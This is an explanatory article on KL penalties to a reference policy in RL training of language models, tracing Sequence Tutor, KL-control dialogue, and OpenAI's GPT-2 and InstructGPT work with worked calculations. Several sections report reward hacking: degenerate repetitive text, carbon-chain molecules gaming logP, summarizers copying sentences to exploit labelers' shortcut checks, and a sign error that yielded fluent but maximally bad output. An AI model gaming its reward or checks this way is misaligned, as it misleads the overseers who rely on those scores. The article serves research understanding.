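# KL penalties to a reference policy as an anchor on pretrained language model behavior

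## What a KL penalty is and what it is meant to preserve

A KL penalty is a term in the objective used to train a language model by reinforcement learning (RL). It reduces the reward in proportion to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model being trained and a frozen earlier model, called the reference policy. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that most systems trained on human preferences use such a penalty, but that many recipes for reasoning models leave it out.

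Researchers added the KL penalty mainly to keep text readable and to stop training from exploiting errors in the reward. Some people think it might also keep a model's habits and values recognizably human, because the reference policy learned from human writing. Whether it can do that depends a good deal on what the penalty measures.

### From text prediction to reward

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. A program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the response ends. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

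$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. In reinforcement learning, a policy is any rule that assigns probabilities to actions. A language model fits the definition, with the next token as the action or, at a coarser grain, the whole response.

Pretraining sets these probabilities by training the model to predict the next token across a very large body of mostly human-written text. The resulting distribution is the pretrained prior. Lambert gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had only pretraining. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it gave George W. Bush and then continued with an executive order, a gambling law and a note about the 2009 calendar, much as a scraped web page might. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same kind of training on example responses, and mostly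 teaches the model to answer. Asked for the capital of France, a pretrained model may continue with more quiz questions, while a fine-tuned one replies that it is Paris.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses instead of learning from example responses. A scorer gives each one a number, and the training algorithm raises the probability of those that scored well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scorer is a reward model, a network that predicts which responses people would prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it is a check, such as a program that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A check on only the final number in a solution gives the same score whether the text before it is good prose or gibberish.

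### Measuring the distance in nats

For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes, the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \Vert Q) = \sum_{y} P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is the average, over samples from $P$, of the log of how many times more probable $P$ makes each sample than $Q$ does. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. It is zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise.

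Suppose a reference policy answers a certain prompt politely 90% of the time and curtly 10% of the time, and that training moves the split to 50–50. The divergence of the new policy from the reference is

$$0.5 \log\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \log\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx -0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 \text{ nats}$$

If training continues until every answer is curt, the KL divergence rises to log(1/0.1), or 2.3 nats. In general, if the policy always does something that the reference does with probability $p$, the divergence is log(1/$p$) nats, provided that the policy otherwise behaves as the reference would.

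A response contains many tokens, and the logarithm turns the product of their probabilities into a sum. The divergence of the whole response is thus the expected sum of the divergences at each token:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\Vert\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

A small KL divergence per token can add up to a large total. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue passages from books in 24 tokens. They steered the total divergence to 6 nats when human labelers rewarded vivid description and to 10 nats when the labelers rewarded cheerfulness, or 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token. A total of 10 nats is enough for the trained model to always produce a kind of continuation that the reference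 would produce about once in 22,000 tries. A 10,000-token chain of reasoning reaches the same total at only 0.001 nats per token, which is easy to overlook on a training chart. Anyone comparing two published KL figures therefore has to know whether each is a total or a per-token figure.

### The objective and the direction of the divergence

With the penalty in place, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

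where $r$ is the reward and the coefficient β (beta) sets the price of one nat. At β = 0 only the reward counts. As β grows, the best policy moves back toward the reference, and the exact optimum turns out to be the reference with each response reweighted by its exponentiated reward. In practice trainers estimate the divergence from the responses they sample.

The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues normalized their reward model to have a variance of 1 on the reference's own samples, so with the β of 0.1 they used for summarizing news articles, a KL divergence of ten nats offset one standard deviation of reward. Other designers set a KL budget, which is a target or cap on how far from the reference the policy may end up.

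The objective averages the KL penalty over the training prompts, so a change in how the model responds to a kind of prompt that never appears in training does not increase the penalty, however large the change is.

The order of the two policies matters just as much, because KL divergence is not symmetric. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, describes the standard penalty as a reverse KL: the samples come from the policy in training, and the cost falls on probability placed where the reference has little. Take a habit that shows up in some share of the reference's responses, and let training change that share while leaving everything else in proportion:

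| Share in the reference | Share after training | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the usual penalty | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \Vert \pi)$, the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0.01 nats | infinite |
| 10% | 0% | 0.11 nats | infinite |
| 50% | 0% | 0.69 nats | infinite |
| 1% | 50% | 1.61 nats | 0.64 nats |

The usual KL penalty is small when training completely removes a behavior, unless the reference policy showed that behavior most of the time, but large when training makes a rare behavior common. For example, if the reference policy raised a moral concern in one response out of a hundred, training could remove those concerns for a penalty of 0.01 nats. A KL penalty in the opposite direction would be infinite in this case, because the reference policy would still produce responses to which the new policy assigns zero probability.

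Training based on the opposite direction, the forward KL, does not necessarily preserve more of a model's earlier behavior. SFT minimizes a forward KL, yet Lambert reports experiments in which it destroyed more of a model's earlier skill than RL did. The forward KL in SFT is computed over the new training examples, so it pushes the model to cover those examples and includes no term for the model's old behavior.

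### An anchor and a speed limit

The KL penalty is easily confused with another restraint in RL algorithms. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind much of RLHF, limits how far each update moves the policy from its previous version. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) did this by clipping in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. For each sampled action, the algorithm computes the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Once the ratio leaves a band, typically 0.8 to 1.2, moving it further in the rewarded direction no longer improves the objective. Clipping removes the incentive for larger changes but does not strictly prevent them. Older trust-region methods explicitly bound the KL divergence between the old and new policies.

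In both cases, PPO replaces the old policy with the current one after every iteration and centers the next band there, so many small updates can add up to a large change. Suppose an action starts with a probability of one in a thousand and each update multiplies that by 1.2, which stays within the band. After 35 updates the probability is 59%. Each update changes the policy by at most about 0.02 nats, but the final policy is 3.4 nats from the original. (The individual divergences can add up to less than the total because KL divergence is not a true distance.) A penalty toward a fixed reference would have applied to the whole 3.4 nats.

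Similar notation adds to the confusion. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) introduces PPO with an objective that subtracts β times a KL divergence, as the anchored objective does, but the second policy is $\pi_{\text{old}}$ rather than $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This penalty limits how far the policy moves in each update, not how far it ends up from the reference policy.

The two restraints also came from different problems. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on simulated robots and Atari games, with policies that learned from scratch and had no prior worth keeping. Clipping gave them the stability they wanted. Over seven robot tasks, the average normalized score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. Language models start from a strong prior, and clipping often has little effect on them. Lambert notes that many runs take only one gradient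 step per batch of samples. At that step the new and old policies are still identical, so every ratio equals 1 and clipping changes nothing. If such a run also has no penalty toward a reference, no explicit term in its objective limits how far the policy moves.

### Fluency, abilities and values

The argument that the penalty preserves human values assumes that pretraining on human text gives a model humanlike habits and values. Training on a reward then favors whatever scores well, including strategies that no human writer would have written down. Those strategies have tiny probabilities under the reference policy, so the KL term penalizes them heavily, and training ends up at high-scoring responses closer to what people do.

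How well a KL penalty preserves pretrained behavior depends on the reference model. According to Lambert, this is most often the instruction-tuned model and sometimes an earlier RL checkpoint. Both have already moved away from the pretrained prior, so the penalty preserves that prior only as far as the earlier training stages did. The early users of the penalty also did not have values in mind. Ziegler and colleagues list its purposes: to keep the output varied, to keep the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are valid, and, in their style tasks, to keep the text coherent and on topic.

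"Staying close to the reference" could preserve fluency, abilities or values, and evidence about one of them is weak evidence about the others.

The KL penalty helps keep a model's output fluent, meaning that it still reads as natural language. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model on an automatic score for positive sentiment without the penalty, it continued a sentimental passage from a novel with "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

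Abilities are what the model can do when asked, such as translating or answering questions about a passage, including tasks the reward doesn't measure. A model can lose some of these and still write perfect sentences. OpenAI used a KL penalty to train InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, but Lambert recounts that the company still mixed pretraining text into the RL stage to repair losses on public language benchmarks.

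A model's values, or more cautiously its dispositions, concern which response it tends to give when several fluent and competent ones are available, such as a candid answer or a flattering one, or an honest solution or one that fools the checker. Because the KL penalty sums over tokens, it can penalize a change in disposition much less than a loss of fluency. Suppose the reference answers dishonestly one time in a hundred, and writes those answers as fluently as the rest. A policy that always answers dishonestly, but otherwise writes as the reference would, has a KL divergence from the reference of log(100), or 4.6 nats, whether the answer runs to 50 tokens or 5,000. A policy that garbles its text by choosing, at every step, a token to which the reference assigns 1% probability adds 4.6 nats per token, or 230 nats over 50 tokens. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.46 units of reward for the dishonest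 answer and 23 for the 50 garbled tokens.

An accident at OpenAI came close to testing this. Ziegler and colleagues describe a coding error that reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL term. As a result, training pushed the model toward what the labelers rated worst while still holding it to natural language. The labelers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The paper calls the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". This is one anecdote, reported without a divergence figure, and the reward was pushing as hard as it could in the wrong direction, so it does not prove that the penalty has no effect on dispositions. It does prove that a model trained under a penalty can remain fluent while its behavior reverses.

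The penalty grows as behavior becomes less likely under the reference policy. A course of action that the reference takes once in a million responses adds 13.8 nats if the trained policy always takes it, and a scheme that needs several unlikely decisions in a row is penalized for each of them. The penalty should therefore discourage behavior that is rare in human writing far more than it discourages lying, flattery or cruelty, which are common there.

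## Sequence Tutor: a music generator held close to its training data

The KL penalty comes from stochastic optimal control, which studies how to steer systems that move partly at random. Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006) describes a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities when left alone. A controller may change those probabilities, at a cost equal to the KL divergence of the new ones from the old. This cost makes the problem much easier to solve. The best new probabilities are the old ones, each multiplied by an exponential factor that is larger for better next states, then rescaled to sum to one. Kappen, Gómez and Opper's *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (2009) writes the cost as a divergence over whole trajectories. Rawlik and colleagues treated the two formulations as equivalent in *Approximate Inference and Stochastic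 Optimal Control* (2010). The reference in this work is whatever the system does without control. In Kappen and colleagues' block-stacking example, the uncontrolled system moves blocks at random, which is not worth preserving for its own sake.

### From uncontrolled dynamics to a model of melodies

In *Tuning Recurrent Neural Networks with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jaques, Gu and colleagues kept the formula but replaced the uncontrolled system with a model of human music. They called the method RL Tuner, then renamed it Sequence Tutor in the version published in 2017.

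Sequence Tutor began with an LSTM, a kind of recurrent neural network, trained to predict the next note in melodies from 30,000 songs in MIDI format. At each step, the network chose among 38 actions, including holding a note and stopping it. It predicted notes with 92% accuracy on melodies it had not seen, but the melodies it composed wandered and tended to repeat the same note over and over.

The researchers then copied the network. They froze one copy, which supplied $p(a \mid s)$, the probability of note $a$ after the melody so far, $s$. They used other copies in deep Q-learning, an RL algorithm in which a network estimates how much reward will follow each possible action. The reward came from hand-written rules based on a textbook of eighteenth-century counterpoint: stay in key, start on the tonic (the home note of the key), avoid playing one note more than four times in a row, follow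 a large leap with a movement back, and play motifs, defined as bars with at least three different notes.

*Tuning Recurrent Networks with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a post Jaques wrote for Magenta, the Google music project where she had been an intern, describes these rules as neither necessary for good music nor an exhaustive account of it. A network trained on them alone might find one simple tune that satisfied them all and play nothing else, which the frozen copy was meant to prevent.

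### The temperature and the missing entropy

The full objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \frac{r(s_t,a_t)}{c} - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\Vert\, p(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

where $r$ is the reward from the rules and $c$ is a constant that the researchers call the temperature. Multiplying everything by $c$ gives the reward minus $c$ times the divergence, so $c$ does the job of β, the price of one nat. The objective that Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, give for training present-day language models has the same form.

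Jaques and colleagues mostly used $c = 0.5$, which made the anchor far too weak to preserve the repeated notes. Suppose the frozen model would repeat a note yet again with 99% probability. A policy that never repeats it must always choose among alternatives that together have 1% probability under the frozen model. The anchor's penalty for this is 4.6 nats, or 2.3 units of reward, whereas the rules subtracted 100 units for each excessive repetition.

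The first version of the method used something simpler than a KL penalty. It added $\log p(a \mid s)$ to the reward, so that a note earned more if the frozen model thought it likely. This looks like almost the same thing, but the KL divergence has another part:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert p) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log p(a \mid s)] + H(\pi)$$

$H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy, which is highest when the policy spreads its probability evenly. Without this term, the best policy always plays the note with the highest total score.

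Suppose that at some point in a melody the frozen model gives G a probability of 50%, E 30% and C 20%, and that the choice doesn't affect later notes. If the rules reward all three notes equally, adding $\log p$ alone makes it best to play G every time. The KL penalty makes it best to keep the 50–30–20 split, because any other split has a positive divergence. If the rules instead reward E by 0.35 units more than the others, which is 0.7 nats at $c = 0.5$, the best policy with $\log p$ alone switches from always playing G to always playing E. With the KL penalty, it moves to about 38% G, 46% E and 15% C. A bonus for likely notes can therefore preserve only the most common choice, while a KL penalty can also preserve variety.

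Sequence Tutor tests three algorithms. Q-learning uses the $\log p$ bonus, while Ψ-learning, adapted from Rawlik's work, and G-learning use the full KL objective. The last two are mathematically equivalent, but a Ψ network learns the whole policy, while a G network learns only a correction, which the program multiplies by the frozen model's probabilities at every note.

### What survived the rules

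The researchers generated 100,000 melodies from each model and counted how well they followed the rules:

| | Original model | Q | Ψ | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in excessively repeated runs | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Large leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Melodies starting on the tonic | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
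| Melodies with a unique highest note | 64.7% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 37.1% |
| Notes outside the key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |

The original model's worst fault nearly disappeared under every algorithm, but the measures in the last two rows got worse. The original model rarely left the key, and both the rules and the frozen copy favored staying in it, yet all three trained models left it more often. With G-learning, more than a quarter of the notes were outside the key. Melodies with a unique highest note also became rarer, although a rule rewarded them. Jaques and colleagues attribute this to the reward's small size, 3 units at the end of a melody. Their discount factor of 0.5 probably weakened its effect further, because it halves the value of a reward for each step it lies in the future. Ten notes before the end, the 3 units were worth 0.003.

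Ψ and G had the same reward, the same reference and the same $c$, so they should have reached the same policy, but they did not. This makes it harder to predict a model's behavior from its objective. Even if the ideal policy under a KL penalty keeps what we want, training may not reach it.

To measure how much the models had retained from the songs, the researchers scored their melodies with the frozen copy. They also trained a comparison model from the same starting weights on the rules alone. Its average $\log p$ fell to −3.65 per note, which corresponds to a probability of 0.026. The researchers call this essentially random, because there are 38 possible actions and 1/38 is also about 0.026. That description slightly overstates the loss. Choosing actions uniformly at random would average −3.64 only where the frozen model gave all 38 equal probability, and would score lower wherever it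 favored some over others. Still, the comparison model had lost most of what it had learned from the songs, since the original had averaged about −0.25 on real melodies it had not seen.

The $\log p$ of the three anchored models also fell as they learned the rules, but it stayed above the comparison model's through 3 million training steps. G-learning kept the highest $\log p$ but scored somewhat lower on the rules. A high $\log p$ does not by itself mean a small divergence, since a model that always plays the most likely note also has a high $\log p$. Raising $c$ increased $\log p$ for all three, but the researchers kept $c$ at 0.5 because they thought the melodies sounded better.

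Listeners broadly agreed with them. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk heard pairs of melodies and gave 192 ratings of which they preferred. They preferred all three trained models to the original, and preferred Q and Ψ to G, the trained model whose notes were most probable under the frozen copy of the original. So some of what the original model had learned was worth losing. But the study did not include the model trained on rules alone, so it doesn't show whether the anchor made the melodies more pleasant. The evidence for that comes from the researchers, who heard traces of the training songs in the samples, including a familiar-sounding riff at the end of one by the Q model.

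### Molecules made of carbon

The 2017 version adds an experiment in which the anchor worked less well. The researchers trained the same kind of network to write molecules in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a string of characters. Only about 30% of its output described valid molecules. They then applied RL with a reward for validity and for three properties useful in a drug: logP (how a substance divides between water and an oily solvent), ease of synthesis, and QED (a general score for how drug-like a molecule is).

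The model could exploit the reward by writing "N" repeatedly, or by writing a long chain of carbon atoms, "CCCCC…", which gets an unrealistically high logP. Staying close to the frozen model was not enough to prevent this, even though that model had learned from the training data. The researchers had to add penalties by hand for strings shorter than any in that data and for runs of carbon longer than any found there.

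Even with the patches and $c = 2.85$, the model drifted toward simple, carbon-heavy molecules. (The reward had a different scale from the musical one, so the higher $c$ does not imply a tighter anchor than 0.5 did.) The share of valid strings rose only from 30.3% to 35.8%. Average logP doubled from 2.07 to 4.21 and synthesis became easier, but QED fell from .678 to .417, even though it was part of the reward. Jaques and colleagues explain that simple strings are more likely to be valid and tend to score well on logP and ease of synthesis, and that carbon was already very probable under the original model.

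A KL penalty penalizes characters that are improbable under the reference policy, but another carbon atom was not improbable. The reference might well have generated each step toward a dull molecule, so the penalty did little to stop the reward from pushing the model in that direction. The researchers suggested improving the reward by giving more weight to QED.

### Dialogue without new conversations

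In 2016 Li and colleagues pretrained a chatbot on dialogue and then trained it further on heuristic rewards alone. Jaques and colleagues objected that nothing in the second stage preserved what the model had learned in the first. Jaques returned to the problem with another group in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019). This time the prior was a pretrained dialogue model, and the reward came from signs of approval, such as positive sentiment, in what people had typed to chatbots.

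The chatbot had to learn from a fixed collection of past conversations, without trying new replies on people during training. This makes Q-learning fragile, because the network may wrongly estimate that some strange reply would earn a high reward. An ordinary RL system would try the reply and correct the estimate, but a system that learns only from old records can't, and it may build its whole policy on such mistakes. A penalty for leaving the pretrained model keeps the policy among replies that a person might plausibly have written.

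The researchers compared KL control, with $c = 2$, against two methods without the penalty. Batch Q was plain Q-learning on the recorded conversations. DBCQ drew candidate words from the pretrained model and picked the one with the highest estimated reward, so it used the pretrained model as a filter but did not penalize divergence from it. In ratings by people who chatted with the bots, the KL-control models did better than both alternatives.

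In sample conversations, the Batch Q bot, trained without the penalty, asked a question at every turn and made its sentences as long as the program allowed, because both habits earned reward. Its English stopped making sense, while the KL-control bot still wrote plausible replies. Users preferred bots trained with the penalty to those trained without it, but not clearly to the pretrained model. According to a footnote, the KL-control bot's quality ratings were no better than that model's. The penalty therefore prevented most of the damage that RL would have done, but did not clearly make the bot better to talk to. In the music study, listeners preferred the tuned melodies to the original model's, but they never heard melodies tuned without the penalty.

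### Why the data should do most of the work

Jaques and colleagues justified the penalty by comparing Sequence Tutor with the translation systems of the time, which used pretraining to reach a reasonable starting point and then optimized a score for translation quality as though it captured the whole task. They argued that the true reward for music or language is unavailable or imperfect, so a model should learn mostly from data and use the reward to correct particular faults. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied the same objective to GPT-2, with human judgments in place of hand-written rules.

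The argument assumes that the reward is incomplete, not that everything in the data is good. Jaques and colleagues clearly did not think all of it was good, since they proposed using their method to reduce the social biases that language models learn from human text. That would mean deliberately accepting the penalty to move the model away from what people had written.

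## Human feedback from GPT-2 to InstructGPT

Most of what people want from text is hard to write as rules like Sequence Tutor's, so Ziegler and colleagues learned the reward from human judgments. Their policy was a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2.

### A reward learned from comparisons

Labelers read a passage with four possible continuations and picked the best. (Showing four instead of two got more information out of each reading of the passage.) The reward model gave each continuation a score $r$, and training fitted the scores to the labelers' choices:

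$$P(\text{labeler picks } b) = \frac{e^{r_b}}{\sum_i e^{r_i}}$$

A continuation that scores one unit above another is thus predicted to be 2.7 times as likely to win. After rescaling the scores, the researchers used PPO to maximize

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

where $\rho$ is the reference policy. For a single response, the penalty can turn into a bonus. If training has halved the probability of some response, the log-ratio is −0.69, and the policy earns an extra 0.69β whenever it still writes that response.

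The KL penalty serves three purposes, each of which makes up for a gap in this reward. It keeps samples varied, which the reward does not encourage. It keeps them close to samples from $\rho$, the only text the reward model initially learned from, because the model's scores for very different text are unreliable. It also keeps them coherent. In the style tasks, labelers judged only how happy or how vivid a continuation was, so the KL term became part of the definition of the task.

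For those style tasks, the reference was a modified version of the pretrained model. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on BookCorpus, a collection of books, and then sharpened its distribution by dividing its logits (the scores that it converts into probabilities) by 0.7. A token that had been 100 times less likely than another became about 720 times less likely, so the KL penalty discouraged rare words more strongly than it would have with the original model as the reference.

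After training on 5,000 comparisons, the model produced continuations that labelers preferred to the reference's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for vividness. Summarization took up to 60,000 comparisons and worked best when the researchers kept collecting labels on the current policy's samples and retraining the reward model. The KL penalty keeps the policy's outputs within the range of text that the reward model scores reliably, and the new labels widen that range.

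### Holding the divergence at a target

Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, the researchers therefore chose a target divergence, $D^*$, and let a controller adjust β. At each step $t$, the controller compares the measured divergence, $D_t$, with the target. It limits the relative error, $e_t$, to between −0.2 and 0.2 and then rescales β:

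$$e_t = \min\left(0.2,\; \max\left(-0.2,\; \frac{D_t}{D^*} - 1\right)\right), \qquad \frac{\beta_{t+1}}{\beta_t} = 1 + \frac{e_t}{10}$$

Suppose the target is 10 nats, β is 0.1, and the policy has drifted to 15 nats. The relative error is 0.5, which the controller clips to 0.2, so β rises by 2% to 0.102. If the next measurement is 11 nats, the error is 0.1, which needs no clipping, so β rises by 1% to 0.103.

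β can never change by more than 2% in one step, but a run has room for many steps. Two million continuations in batches of 1,024 make about 1,950 batches. If the controller acts once per batch, β can double in 35 of them.

The controller also lowers β when the divergence is below the target. At the start of training the divergence is zero, so the error is at its lower limit of −0.2 and β falls by 2% per step until the divergence approaches the target. This makes the target different from a cap, because if the reward has little effect on the policy, the controller keeps weakening the penalty until the policy moves.

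### More reward, less natural text

To see how reward rises with divergence from the reference, Ziegler and colleagues used a smaller, 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and a reward they knew exactly. A classifier trained on Amazon reviews scored each continuation by the log odds that it was positive. They could then estimate the best possible reward at each divergence by sampling many continuations from the reference and reweighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$.

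Policies further from the reference earned more reward but wrote less natural text. After 2 million continuations, PPO still fell well short of the estimated optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap. So a policy may be close to its reference partly because training stopped early.

The estimate of the optimum works only at small divergences because it relies on samples from the reference policy. At 10 nats, sampling can still find text that the optimal policy is likely to produce. At 20 nats, such text may appear only once in 485 million samples. PPO kept finding higher rewards in this range, but the researchers could no longer check how close it was to the optimum.

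They also trained policies on the same reward with no penalty. One of these gave the "These These These" sentence quoted earlier as both published continuations of each of three unrelated passages. A second policy had an entropy bonus but no penalty. Its continuations varied, but they were strings like "Love this ride instantly tightly" mixed with the names Liam and Chloe. Both policies averaged about +8 on the classifier, meaning it rated their output 99.97% likely to be positive.

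The entropy part of the KL penalty was therefore not enough by itself to keep the text readable.

### A copier and a sign error

For summaries, the reference was GPT-2 without the fine-tuning on books, and β was fixed at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. The researchers call the trained models "smart copiers". The models copied 98% of the sentences in their news summaries and 71% of those in their Reddit summaries whole from the source.

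The penalty did little to discourage copying, because the reference policy already copied sometimes. Its news summaries opened with the article's first three words 10.4% of the time, and training raised that to 77.6%. A shift of that size requires a KL divergence of at least 1.25 nats, so at β = 0.1 it could reduce the reward by as little as an eighth of a standard deviation. Copying entire sentences must have increased the penalty, but perhaps not by much, since language models tend to assign high probability to the rest of a sentence once they have begun to repeat it.

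Copying had an advantage in accuracy. The researchers found 29 of 30 copied news summaries accurate, compared with 6 of 30 from the reference. But labelers also preferred the copying model's summaries to human-written ones, 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit. The researchers took this as a sign that some labelers were checking for copied text because it was quick to do. The model had learned to exploit this shortcut while still producing fluent text.

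The sign error described earlier, after which a model wrote only sexually explicit text, is a more extreme case. A programmer had reorganized some code and accidentally reversed the reward. Reversing the whole of $R$ would have produced

$$-r(x,y) + \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

which pays the policy for leaving the reference and should lead to gibberish. But the error also reversed the sign of the penalty inside $R$. The combination that fits the researchers' account is that the two reversals of the penalty canceled out, and training maximized

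$$-r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

This is an ordinary penalized objective with a terrible reward. The reference policy was trained on fiction, so explicit scenes were probably not very rare in its output. For illustration, if one in a thousand of its continuations were explicit, a policy that always wrote such continuations would be 6.9 nats away, within the 10-nat target of the published happiness runs. The KL term is the same whether the reward is $r$ or $-r$, so it restrains a move toward the best text as much as a move toward the worst.

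The researchers were asleep during the run and found the problem only after training had finished. They suggested letting any labeler halt training, as workers can stop a Toyota assembly line by pulling a cord.

### A fine-tuned reference

OpenAI's next summarization project used a different reference policy. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3-style models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. They used the resulting SFT models as both the starting point for RL and the reference. They gave only two purposes for the penalty: preserving variety and keeping outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. Their labelers judged the overall quality of a summary, so the penalty no longer had to define part of the task.

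An SFT reference protects the changes made by fine-tuning. Suppose a pretrained model shows some behavior in 10% of its responses and fine-tuning cuts that to 0.1%. A policy that always shows the behavior is 2.3 nats from the pretrained model but 6.9 nats from the fine-tuned one, so the penalty now discourages the return of a behavior that was fairly common in the pretrained model. The new reference was still trained on human writing, but most recently on a narrow sample that the researchers had filtered by subject, length and profanity.

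Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RL model's summaries to the users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Some of the gain came from writing longer summaries, and controlling for length reduced the preference for the RL models by about 5 points.

The main runs used β = 0.05. With weaker penalties, labelers eventually liked the summaries less even as the reward model's predictions rose. The researchers published samples from a policy with a divergence of 250 nats. Summaries had at most 48 tokens, so that is at least 5.2 nats per token, compared with 0.25 to 0.42 in the GPT-2 style tasks. One summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" Others, about a landlord, a roommate and an employee, contain the phrase "despite tried reasonable compromise offer".

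These summaries still convey roughly what each post was about, but the model had lost its spelling, grammar and variety. In the sign-error run, by contrast, the policy stayed fluent while its content became as bad as possible. The strength of the penalty probably explains the difference, since a penalty weak enough to allow a KL divergence of 250 nats cannot preserve even fluency.

### InstructGPT

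In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended the method from summaries to almost anything OpenAI's customers asked for. About 40 contractors wrote example responses and ranked the models' outputs. The resulting InstructGPT models came in three sizes, the largest with 175 billion parameters.

The researchers trained two kinds of supervised model. They trained the reported baseline on the example responses for 16 epochs. They trained the other kind, which served as the starting point and reference for RL, for only two epochs, with 10% pretraining data mixed in. The second kind probably stayed closer to GPT-3, though the researchers chose this recipe because it helped RL.

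"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", the InstructGPT paper, set the KL coefficient β to 0.02. Labelers rated models trained with different values of β, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02, while both 0 and 2 gave poor ratings. Some penalty therefore improved the model in the labelers' judgment, but too much held back the improvements they wanted.

The β values from these projects are on different scales. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward to a variance of 1. The later projects only shifted their rewards so that human-written responses averaged zero. In those projects, a one-unit difference in reward corresponds to predicted odds of 2.7 to 1 that a labeler would prefer the higher-scoring response.

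| | Reference policy | β | Nats that cost one unit of reward | One unit of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, news | Pretrained GPT-2 | 0.1 | 10 | One standard deviation |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit | Pretrained GPT-2 | 0.03 | 33 | One standard deviation |
| Stiennon and colleagues | SFT model | 0.05 | 20 | Odds of 2.7 to 1 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | SFT model with 10% pretraining data | 0.02 | 50 | Odds of 2.7 to 1 |

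InstructGPT's KL penalty subtracts 0.2 units of reward for a divergence of ten nats from the reference policy. A gain in reward offsets this if the reward model predicts that labelers would choose the new response over the old one just 55% of the time. Ten nats can be enough to make even a very rare response certain, so the penalty is a weak anchor against shifts toward any behavior that labelers even slightly prefer.

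### Whether the penalty preserved abilities

InstructGPT followed instructions much better than GPT-3 but got worse at several standard tests. Ouyang and colleagues tried to repair this by adding a second term to the objective:

$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi(x)\right]$$

This is ordinary next-token training on the text that GPT-3 had learned from. The researchers set γ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every RL episode. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included a few solved examples:

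| | GPT-3 | Supervised baseline | RL with KL penalty | RL with KL penalty and pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning about a passage (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible ending (accuracy) | 79.1% | 74.1% | 75.9% | 82.0% |

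With only the KL penalty, the model lost a quarter of its score on SQuADv2 and a third on translation. Most of that loss seems to have come from RL, because the supervised baseline had lost much less, though that baseline is only a rough guide to the reference policy, which was trained differently. Adding pretraining text during RL recovered most of the loss, and labelers liked the resulting model about as much as the one trained without it.

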